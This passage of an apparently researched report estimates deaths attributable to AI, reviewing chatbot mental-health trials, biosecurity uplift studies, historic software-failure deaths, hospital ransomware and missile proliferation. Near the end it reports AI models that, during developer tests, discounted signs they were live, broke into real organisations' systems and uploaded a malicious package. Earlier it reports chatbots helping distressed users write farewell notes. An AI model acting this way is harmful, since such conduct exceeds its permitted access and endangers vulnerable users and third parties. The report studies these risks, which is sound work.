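Pollution deaths count only under the wider definition, so they can go into the baseline as a separate line. Fifteen percent of Muller's two totals is about 70 to 160 deaths a year in the United States. Even the lower figure exceeds the 50 deaths a year in the high count of recorded deaths outside war. A chatbot effect of 0.1% would add another 72 deaths. If that effect grew to 1%, those deaths would rise tenfold, but a study of average users would still need well over a billion people in each group to detect it.

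## Controlled experiments on chatbot harm and help with attacks

Disputes over chatbot deaths are about what would have happened without the chatbot. Population estimates rest on an assumption about this, but researchers can test it with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to use the AI or go without it. Random assignment spreads lonely, ill and determined people across both groups, so if the groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the AI probably caused the difference.

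No such trial can use deaths as its outcome. An ethics board wouldn't let researchers keep giving suicidal people a chatbot suspected of causing suicides, or let a volunteer use a weapon to see whether it worked. Suicides are also too rare to measure in trials of this size. At the world suicide rate, researchers would have to run a four-week trial of 1,000 people about 145 times to expect one suicide.

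Trials therefore measure a substitute for deaths, such as how lonely people feel or how far they get with a laboratory task. Other evidence is needed to link the substitute to deaths, and that link is usually the weaker part of the argument.

### Chatbots and their users' state of mind

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran one of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

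On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. We can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. The researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

Random assignment does allow a comparison between versions of the chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned the neutral voice were less lonely than people who typed, by about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than people who could choose any topic, by about 0.03 points. Average differences this small are unlikely to have much effect on suicide.

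Heavy users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they had been earlier. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may not have been the cause. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

The trial also provides little evidence about the kind of use that leads to lawsuits. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. They exchanged roughly 80 messages a week each, whereas Bowen Wan, the engineer who died after reducing her epilepsy medication, exchanged more than 1,500. If ChatGPT were harmless to nearly everyone and very dangerous to a few people like her, the trial's results would probably not have revealed that danger.

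Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, has better evidence because its trial included a group without a chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 used Therabot (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025), and the others went on a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

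A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app may feel better partly because they expect to. The result also doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. Heinz and colleagues contrast Therabot with companion chatbots, which nobody has trained or evaluated for treating mental illness.

Even a good trial of 1,000 people could miss an effect that kills many. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death. Suppose chatbots made one in 1,000 of 800 million users chronically lonely, and 0.5% of those 800,000 people would otherwise die in a given year. If loneliness causes the higher risk, a 30% increase would add 1,200 deaths to the expected 4,000. In a trial the size of Fang and colleagues', the same effect would make about one more person chronically lonely. A benefit of the same size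 would be just as hard to detect.

### Tests of answers about suicide

Researchers can also test the chatbot instead of its users. In one study, researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinical experts sort them into five levels of risk. In 2024 they asked three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each question 100 times, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. When the study came out in August 2025, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time.

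The researchers only recorded whether a model answered or else declined or referred the user to a hotline. They did not rate the quality of the answers. They also tested single questions, while the court cases involved months of conversation, and the user's history should have changed the reply.

Later tests used longer conversations and found a different type of failure. In May 2026 the company Mpathic found that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct prompts about suicide but did badly when the signs of risk were subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

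Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

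Models often urged users to seek support and then, in the same reply, gave them what they had asked for. This matters for the dispute over Adam Raine because a referral to crisis resources doesn't cancel the harm of anything else in the message.

If bad replies cause some suicides, these improvements should reduce the share of suicides attributable to them. The tests can't show by how much, because they use simulated users, who have no actual suicide risk that a reply could raise or lower.

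The experiments don't show whether general chatbots are harmful or protective on average. The best evidence of a benefit comes from a specialised product, while the main evidence of harm comes from people who chose to chat more. The case records are still the better basis for a baseline, and the trials give no reason to add or subtract thousands of hidden suicides.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second group of experiments measures uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than with other sources such as a web search. Most concern biology, because a biological attack could kill far more people than any incident in the case records.

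*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, both groups attempted tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

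Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI could have cut novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

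Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the easiest core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A model that pools all the tasks estimates a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

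Part of the problem was that novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. Models often gave wrong answers on the hardest task, and the group with AI lost confidence in it over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from text.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists, who knew the most about such work, were furthest off, at 40%.

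Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to add much evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done this kind of work. The pilot had ten or fewer participants, according to Hong and colleagues. Anthropic found no uplift in a 2024 pilot with eight people, all of whom did surprisingly well on basic tasks.

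### Tasks on a screen

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

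| Outcome | With AI, relative to internet alone | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| A typical laboratory task, pooled estimate (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Accuracy on screen (Zhang) | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

Developers mostly run trials in which people write plans and experts grade them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. In July 2025, the institute listed no such trials for six other developers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with access to its Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference.

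In another series of trials, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders counted critical failures, each of which would ruin the whole procedure, out of a possible 18. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, Anthropic gives these results:

| Model | Score relative to internet alone | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
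| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The company had said in advance that a score more than twice that of the internet group would be an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 came just short, at 1.97 times. With only ten people using the model and 11 in the comparison group, the difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't meaningful. The Opus 4.5 groups also had four days, while the Opus 4 groups had two.

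In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment comparing 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview with six who used only the internet. The people with AI did significantly better, averaging 4.3 critical failures, but none of them wrote a complete protocol. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, worse than an earlier group with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group may have done worse only because it had one day less, or because averages over ten people vary a lot by chance.

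Anthropic's more recent tests rely more on participants' own ratings. According to Anthropic, five teams of non-experts in June 2026 reported moderate to high uplift from Claude Mythos 5 in planning a biological catastrophe, but every plan had critical gaps. The company also ran an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI expert, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams of specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists slightly outperformed the generalists. These exercises suggest that AI can narrow the gap between generalists and specialists, but they don't measure how much either group gained from it, because everyone had AI.

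Anthropic designs these trials and sells the models, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Even so, its published figures show models becoming more helpful in them. It describes the remaining risk of a catastrophe involving known types of weapon, given its safeguards, as "low, but still not negligible".

### From a better score to a death

A protocol with two critical failures would fail, as would one with nine, so the number of deaths would be the same. Cutting the average number of critical failures from 8.36 to 4.3 might therefore have made no practical difference.

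But the chance of a flawless protocol can change much more than the average number of failures does. If failures occurred independently and at random, that chance would be about e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average. About one protocol in 4,300 would be flawless with an average of 8.36, and about one in 74 with an average of 4.3, nearly 60 times as many. The real chance is probably lower, since almost everyone seems to fail at certain steps. All but two of Anthropic's participants had at least four critical failures. Still, the number of flawless protocols could stay at zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

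A flawless protocol still has to work in someone's hands. Anthropic notes that even experts find the procedure difficult, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows how badly most novices do at simpler tasks with every material provided. Their participants also worked on the steps separately and never had to set up a laboratory. A real attacker would need the intention to kill many people, the materials and the patience, and would have to avoid detection. Roughly:

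*yearly chance of a disaster = serious attempts × chance of a sound plan × chance that the laboratory work succeeds × chance that the attack then kills many people*

The trials measure parts of the two middle terms. How much AI can raise these terms depends on the attacker's skill. A novice with a 1% chance of producing a sound plan could improve up to a hundredfold, while an expert with an 80% chance could improve by a factor of at most 1.25. AI could also increase the number of attempts by making an attack look feasible, even if it isn't, but no trial can measure that effect.

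The participants usually had models without safeguards, but the public gets versions with filters. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help attackers who have basic technical training. If such filters work, the trials overstate the help an attacker would get from the public versions.

The trials can also understate how much AI would help an attacker. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot what had gone wrong. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, adds that people may need months to learn to use a new model well and to build tools around it. An attacker with a year to prepare could therefore get more help from the same model than a volunteer with eight weeks.

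### How quickly the results went out of date

Companies released four new leading models during Hong and colleagues' trial, according to METR. GPT-5 came out on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the trial ended. When the results were published in February 2026, better models were available than the ones participants had used for most of the summer. The newest models in December 2026 are several generations newer.

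In the protocol trials, Claude Opus 4, one of the models that the novices could use, led to an average of 8.36 critical failures, about twice as many as Mythos Preview the following spring. This doesn't mean that laboratory success has also doubled, because improved written advice doesn't give novices better manual skills. But the upper limit of 2.62 on a typical laboratory task applies only to the models of mid-2025.

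METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year to organise. Once Parry and colleagues' forecasters knew the 2025 result, they expected 7% of the AI group to finish all three core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These are modest increases, but the same forecasters' first predictions were too high by a factor of five, and their new ones could be too low.

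### What uplift adds to the risk of a disaster

The biology trials are relevant to the rare-disaster part of the formula for yearly deaths, but they add no deaths to the baseline for 2025 and 2026.

Suppose novices without AI have a yearly probability *p* of causing a disaster, and AI multiplies it by *u*. The part of the risk that AI causes is then

*p × (u − 1)*

If the uplift is 1.42, the pooled laboratory estimate for 2025, AI adds 0.42*p* to the risk, where *p* is the risk without AI. A tenfold rise in that added risk, to 4.2*p*, requires an uplift of 5.2, less than four times the 2025 estimate. A hundredfold rise requires an uplift of 43. The trial can't exclude a true uplift of exactly 1 in 2025, in which case AI added none of this risk and a tenfold or hundredfold rise from that level would be meaningless.

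This assumes that the chance of a disaster grows in proportion to success in the laboratory, which the forecasters didn't expect. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finished the core tasks, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose only about 2.3-fold. Novices account for only part of that risk, which also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. By the forecasters' estimates, a fivefold uplift would add about 1.3 times the original risk, while the simple formula gives four times.

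## Deaths from ordinary software failures and cyberattacks

Computers controlled dangerous machines decades before AI did, so their record is the nearest thing to a precedent for how deaths grow as a technology spreads. Because nearly all the software in this section follows fixed rules, the deaths it caused fall outside the working definition and are not counted in the baseline.

### A count up to 1992

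MacKenzie (1996), a sociologist of technology, reprints in *Knowing Machines* his 1994 attempt to count every accidental death worldwide, up to the end of 1992, in which a computer had played an important part. He started by going through every issue of a newsletter for computer professionals in which Peter Neumann and his readers had been collecting reports of computer failures since 1976. He then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each death, and dropped cases in which the computer turned out to have mattered little.

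Most of the newsletter's reports came from English-language newspapers, which were unlikely to miss an airliner crash but could easily miss the death of a factory worker crushed by an automatic hoist. MacKenzie checked factory deaths separately and concluded that the newsletter had missed many of them.

He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, including a pacemaker. The computer had to be an important cause of the death but did not have to be the only one, so he included deaths from mistakes that a system's design had encouraged and from people trusting a machine too much. He left out deaths caused by weapons that worked as intended.

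| Main computer-related cause | Deaths to end of 1992 |
|---|---|
| Problems between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" |
| Physical faults, mostly suspected radio interference | 48 |
| Software errors | 30 |
| Too little information to say | 9 |

These add up to 1,075 plus the "tens", which MacKenzie rounds to 1,100, give or take 1,000. The margin, which isn't a statistical confidence interval, reflects his view that a strict definition could cut the total to about 100 and that unreported deaths might add another 1,000.

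The "tens" are cancer patients at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England. When the hospital computerised its treatment planning in 1982, staff kept entering a correction by hand, not realising that the new software already made it. The code had no bug, but about 1,000 patients got too little radiation over nine years because the correction was applied twice. Of the 492 whom this may have harmed, 401 had died by mid-1993. Most of them would have died anyway, and the clinical assessment was that the error had killed tens of people rather than hundreds.

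The largest entry is the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down. The ship's computer had correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. Their large display couldn't show altitude in real time.

About 92% of the deaths came from problems in how people and computers worked together, and only 3% from faulty code. MacKenzie is cautious about the exact percentages because three airliners lost in 1979, 1983 and 1988 account for 816 of the deaths. If a coding error had brought down one of them, the share for software errors would have been more than a quarter. He also suspects that software errors cause more deaths than the record shows, because they leave no physical evidence for investigators to find.

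MacKenzie was puzzled that computers had killed so few people, given how error-prone they were. He thought this was because engineers distrusted computers and surrounded them with mechanical locks and backup systems. The makers of the Therac-25 removed some of these safeguards.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours the beam went into the patient directly. For deeper ones the machine made the beam about 100 times stronger and put a metal target in its path to turn it into X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct what happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986:

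1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she had meant "e" for electrons, and quickly went back and changed it.
2. The program had already read the first entry and was spending about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. The routine that controlled the beam's strength missed her correction.
3. Another routine did register the correction and set up the machine for electrons. The beam now had the strength for X-rays but no target in front of it.
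4. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received almost nothing. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and reportedly said an overdose was impossible, so the clinic put the machine back into use. Within days the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died three weeks after his treatment. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until he could trigger the fault himself, which took practice because it occurred only when the correction was typed quickly.

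In January 1987 a different bug injured a patient in Yakima, Washington. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the machine's position, and it skipped the check when the counter was zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. The patient already had terminal cancer and died that April from complications of the overdose. MacKenzie counts only the two deaths in Texas, but a definition that includes hastened deaths would probably add this one.

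Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. Fixing one suspected fault at a time did not stop the accidents. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer changed a set of switches and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but both Texas patients were overdosed and died after that change.

According to Leveson and Turner, the harm ended in February 1987, when regulators in the United States and Canada had the company tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. The company then added hardware that could cut off the beam whatever the software did. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same data-entry bug but had kept its protective circuits, so the bug blew fuses and hurt nobody.

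### The Patriot missile's clock

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have tried to intercept it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the system kept time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. The result was too small by about one part in a million, and the error grew for as long as the system stayed on:

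*360,000 seconds (100 hours) × 0.00000095 = about 0.34 seconds*

A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. After eight hours of running, the radar searched 55 metres from the right place. After about 20 hours the error reached 137 metres, enough for the radar to lose the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours, and its error was 687 metres. MacKenzie adds that an upgrade had introduced a more accurate conversion but left the old one in one place in the program, so different parts of the same calculation used different times.

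Israeli forces had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The US Army corrected the software by February 16, and on February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

The bug caused at most 28 deaths, because a working Patriot might have missed. If a working Patriot had an even chance of saving the barracks, the expected number of deaths caused by the bug is 14.

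### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157, for a total of 346 deaths, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Those deaths, from one piece of software, equal almost a third of MacKenzie's worldwide count.

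The software, called MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down if the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again after the pilots pulled it up. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals.

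MCAS worked as its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong. Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineers for "faulty technical assumptions", its managers for a lack of transparency, and the Federal Aviation Administration for "grossly insufficient oversight" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

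Regulators grounded the plane in March 2019. It began returning to service in late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and push only once, with a force the pilots could overcome. If regulators had grounded it after the first crash, the 157 people on the second plane would have lived. At Tyler and Dhahran, too, somebody had evidence of the fault before the last people died, but the machines stayed in use.

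### Did deaths rise with the amount of software?

MacKenzie found no well-documented death before 1978, so his 1,075 deaths span 15 years, an average of about 72 a year. The best source for a longer period is *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, by Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014). They searched news archives from 1980 to mid-2012 for the word "glitch", used a program to group 386,381 articles into stories, and read a sample. In the sample, 3,977 stories were actually about software, and 47 of these reported a total of at least 1,691 deaths. They scaled this up to an estimated 35,000 software stories and got about 15,000 deaths.

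The larger number is probably much too high. The sample included every story with six or more articles and only some of the rest. Plane crashes get a lot of articles, so most of the worst disasters were in the sample, and multiplying them by nine counts crashes that never happened. The smaller number is probably too low because it leaves out stories that weren't sampled and stories that never used the word "glitch".

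| Count | Period | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie | 1978–1992 | 1,075 (about 100 to 2,100) | 72 (7 to 140) |
| Ko and colleagues, sample only | 1980–mid-2012 | 1,691 | 52 |
| Ko and colleagues, scaled up | 1980–mid-2012 | 15,000 | 460 |

All these totals also depend on how much of the blame for each death is assigned to software. The trade magazine Baseline lists the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people, as a software-related accident. A jury found the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible. A count of all deaths linked to software would include all 159, while a count weighted by the jury's finding would include 27.

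None of the evidence shows a clear rise in deaths. MacKenzie couldn't establish a trend because the three airliners dominated his count. In the news study, the share of software stories reporting a death rose over the three decades, but by no more than chance could explain. Reports of injuries did rise significantly. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008) found that failures of critical infrastructure were becoming more frequent and that about three-quarters of them involved software, but that they had killed few people. Perrow noted that the increase might come from wider use of software and not from a higher failure rate.

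Over the same years, the number of personal computers grew from a few million to more than a billion. If deaths had grown in proportion, there would have been far more than even the scaled-up figure of 460 a year. But most of those computers had no way to kill anyone, so a more useful measure of exposure would be something like hours flown under computer control or radiation treatments given. MacKenzie had no such figures, and he warned that the past was a poor guide because computers were taking over more dangerous jobs. The record is good evidence that deaths needn't grow in proportion to the amount of software, but much weaker evidence that software became safer where it could kill. How deaths from AI grow will depend partly on how directly it controls physical things.

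### Ransomware in hospitals

Attackers can also make software fail. Ransomware locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. In a hospital, nurses may then be unable to see which drugs a patient is allergic to, staff have to carry laboratory results by hand, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Attacked hospitals may differ from hospitals that are never attacked, for example by having older computers or less money, so Neprash and colleagues compared each attacked hospital with others that were not attacked until at least five weeks later.

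The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Looking only at these patients is sensible because an attack changes who arrives afterwards. If ambulances took the sickest people elsewhere, the death rate among new arrivals could fall even while care got worse.

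An early version of the study put the rise at 20% to 35%, as Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and about four in 100 do during an attack, according to SecureWorld (2024). On the published figures, the attacks caused roughly a quarter of the deaths among patients exposed to them.

Researchers estimated in 2023 that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or about 7 to 11 a year. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive farther. The number is still small given how much damage the attacks did, mainly because each one disrupts a hospital for only a few weeks.

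The dozens of deaths in the Medicare estimate are statistical, and officials have tied very few individual deaths to such attacks. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to bypass a hacked hospital in Düsseldorf, and concluded that she would have died anyway. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a 2024 attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death because a test result took too long to arrive.

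Ransomware attacks on American health care more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, before capable AI tools existed. If AI now added as many successful attacks each year as there were in an average year of that period, they would kill another seven to 11 Medicare patients a year, raising the low baseline of about 50 AI-caused deaths by 14% to 22%. To raise that baseline tenfold through ransomware alone, AI would have to add roughly 40 to 65 times that many attacks. Counting younger patients and other countries would lower that multiple, perhaps by a lot.

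### AI break-ins and AI-found flaws in 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests by their developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

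AI has also become good at finding flaws in widely used software. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Within five days, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left open on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

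Nobody is known to have died because of the break-ins or the PHP flaws. If a model had shut down a hospital's records during a test and caused a patient's death, the death would clearly count as AI-caused, because the model itself took the action. A death from the PHP flaws would be harder to classify. It would count only if attackers would not have found the flaw by then without AI, and its discovery also allowed website owners to fix it.

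## Whether software harms scale like weapons harms

Deaths from ordinary software didn't clearly rise as computers spread, which fits the doubts of Zed Tarar, the forum poster who had worked on Libya's loose missiles. He had helped to buy up man-portable air-defence systems (MANPADS), and wrote that these, like other munitions, have a "linear causal relationship" with harm, whereas software's link to harm is tenuous. He accepted that cars and aircraft need safe software but saw nothing new in that, and thought that anyone who wants neural networks treated differently from every other system should have to justify it.

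Two commenters had argued the other way. The one who predicted the rise said it might not happen if progress in AI stalled, or if AI stayed too unreliable for life-critical work and was kept out of it. The other thought the case for great harm from misuse was much more straightforward than the case for extinction, because people have fairly consistently misused powerful new technologies to kill.

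If harm scales linearly with the number of weapons, ten times as many weapons cause ten times as much harm. In the formula for yearly deaths, exposure would grow while deaths per unit of exposure stayed the same. Libya is a good test case because its government may have lost control of thousands of missiles within a few months.

### Libya's missing missiles

Rebels and looters emptied many of the Libyan government's arms depots in 2011. The general who led US forces in Africa told Congress that Libya had had as many as 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile systems. US officials later explained that he meant major components, such as missiles and launchers, not complete systems. Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* (2015) cites two inventories that put Libya's total imports since the 1970s at roughly 18,000 missiles. The stock in 2011 was smaller because the army had already used some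 and NATO bombing destroyed others.

In a February 2012 speech carried by Scoop, a US official called the recovery work in Libya the most extensive American effort ever against the spread of these missiles. The teams had secured or accounted for about 5,000 missiles and components by then. In 2013 a British official put the number still missing at between 3,000 and 12,000.

Some of them travelled far. UN investigators matched launch tubes found in Lebanon, Mali, Tunisia and the Central African Republic to shipments to Libya, although the one in the Central African Republic may have left Libya before the war. But in the four years after the looting, nobody documented a missile attack on an airliner in North Africa. The only confirmed hit on any aircraft in the region killed five soldiers in an Egyptian military helicopter in January 2014. That missile was probably a newer model that Libya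 isn't known to have owned.

The Small Arms Survey gives several reasons. Nearly all of Libya's missiles were first-generation Strela-2 types, and most were well past their shelf life of 10 to 20 years. Even when the Strela-2 was newer, only about 3% of those that Afghan fighters fired at Soviet aircraft hit their targets. Militias also wanted to keep the missiles as bargaining chips, and many commanders feared for their own families, who flew on Libyan airlines.

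### Is the relationship linear?

The worldwide record doesn't look linear either. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 study by Zeigler, Hou and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, counted 65 attacks on civilian airliners, which killed more than 1,000 people. There were eight in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and seven in the 2000s. The last was in 2007, and the study found none from 2008 to 2018.

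Other counts are lower. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* reports more than 50 attacks and almost 1,000 deaths, and the Washington Examiner's *News Summary* (2013) cites State Department figures of 40 aircraft hit and more than 800 deaths. RAND's count includes missiles that missed and three plots foiled before launch, which explains some of the difference.

American auditors estimated in 2004 that 500,000 to 750,000 of these missiles existed and that about 1% were outside government control, which would be 5,000 to 7,500. If only 3,000 of Libya's missiles reached armed groups, that number rose by at least 40%. With seven attacks in the 2000s, a proportional increase would have led to about seven more between 2012 and 2018, and there were none. Attacks tend to come in clusters, so seven is a rough expectation, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation for zero. (RAND's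 count leaves out military aircraft, so it could miss Libyan missiles that hit those after 2015.)

War seems to matter more than the number of missiles. Of the 65 attacks, 59 happened in countries at war. One rebel group in Angola carried out 22 of them, and there have been none in Angola since its civil war ended in 2002. The type of plane matters too. In RAND's data, 34 of the 41 propeller planes that were attacked crashed, compared with seven of the 17 jets.

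The missiles are still dangerous. IFALPA's *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, estimates that armed groups and other non-state actors hold several thousand of them. It argues that more people have learned to use them in recent wars, which makes a successful shot more likely. Two past attacks each killed more than 100 people, so one hit on a large jet could exceed the death toll of an average decade.

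Guns are a fairer test of Tarar's claim than missiles with dead batteries, because they are easier to use. In *The Social Costs of Gun Ownership* (2006), the economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig compared changes in gun ownership and homicide across US counties and states over 20 years. The United States has no national register of guns, so they used the share of suicides committed with a gun as a stand-in for the share of households that own one. They estimated that when gun ownership rises by 10%, homicides rise by 1% to 3%.

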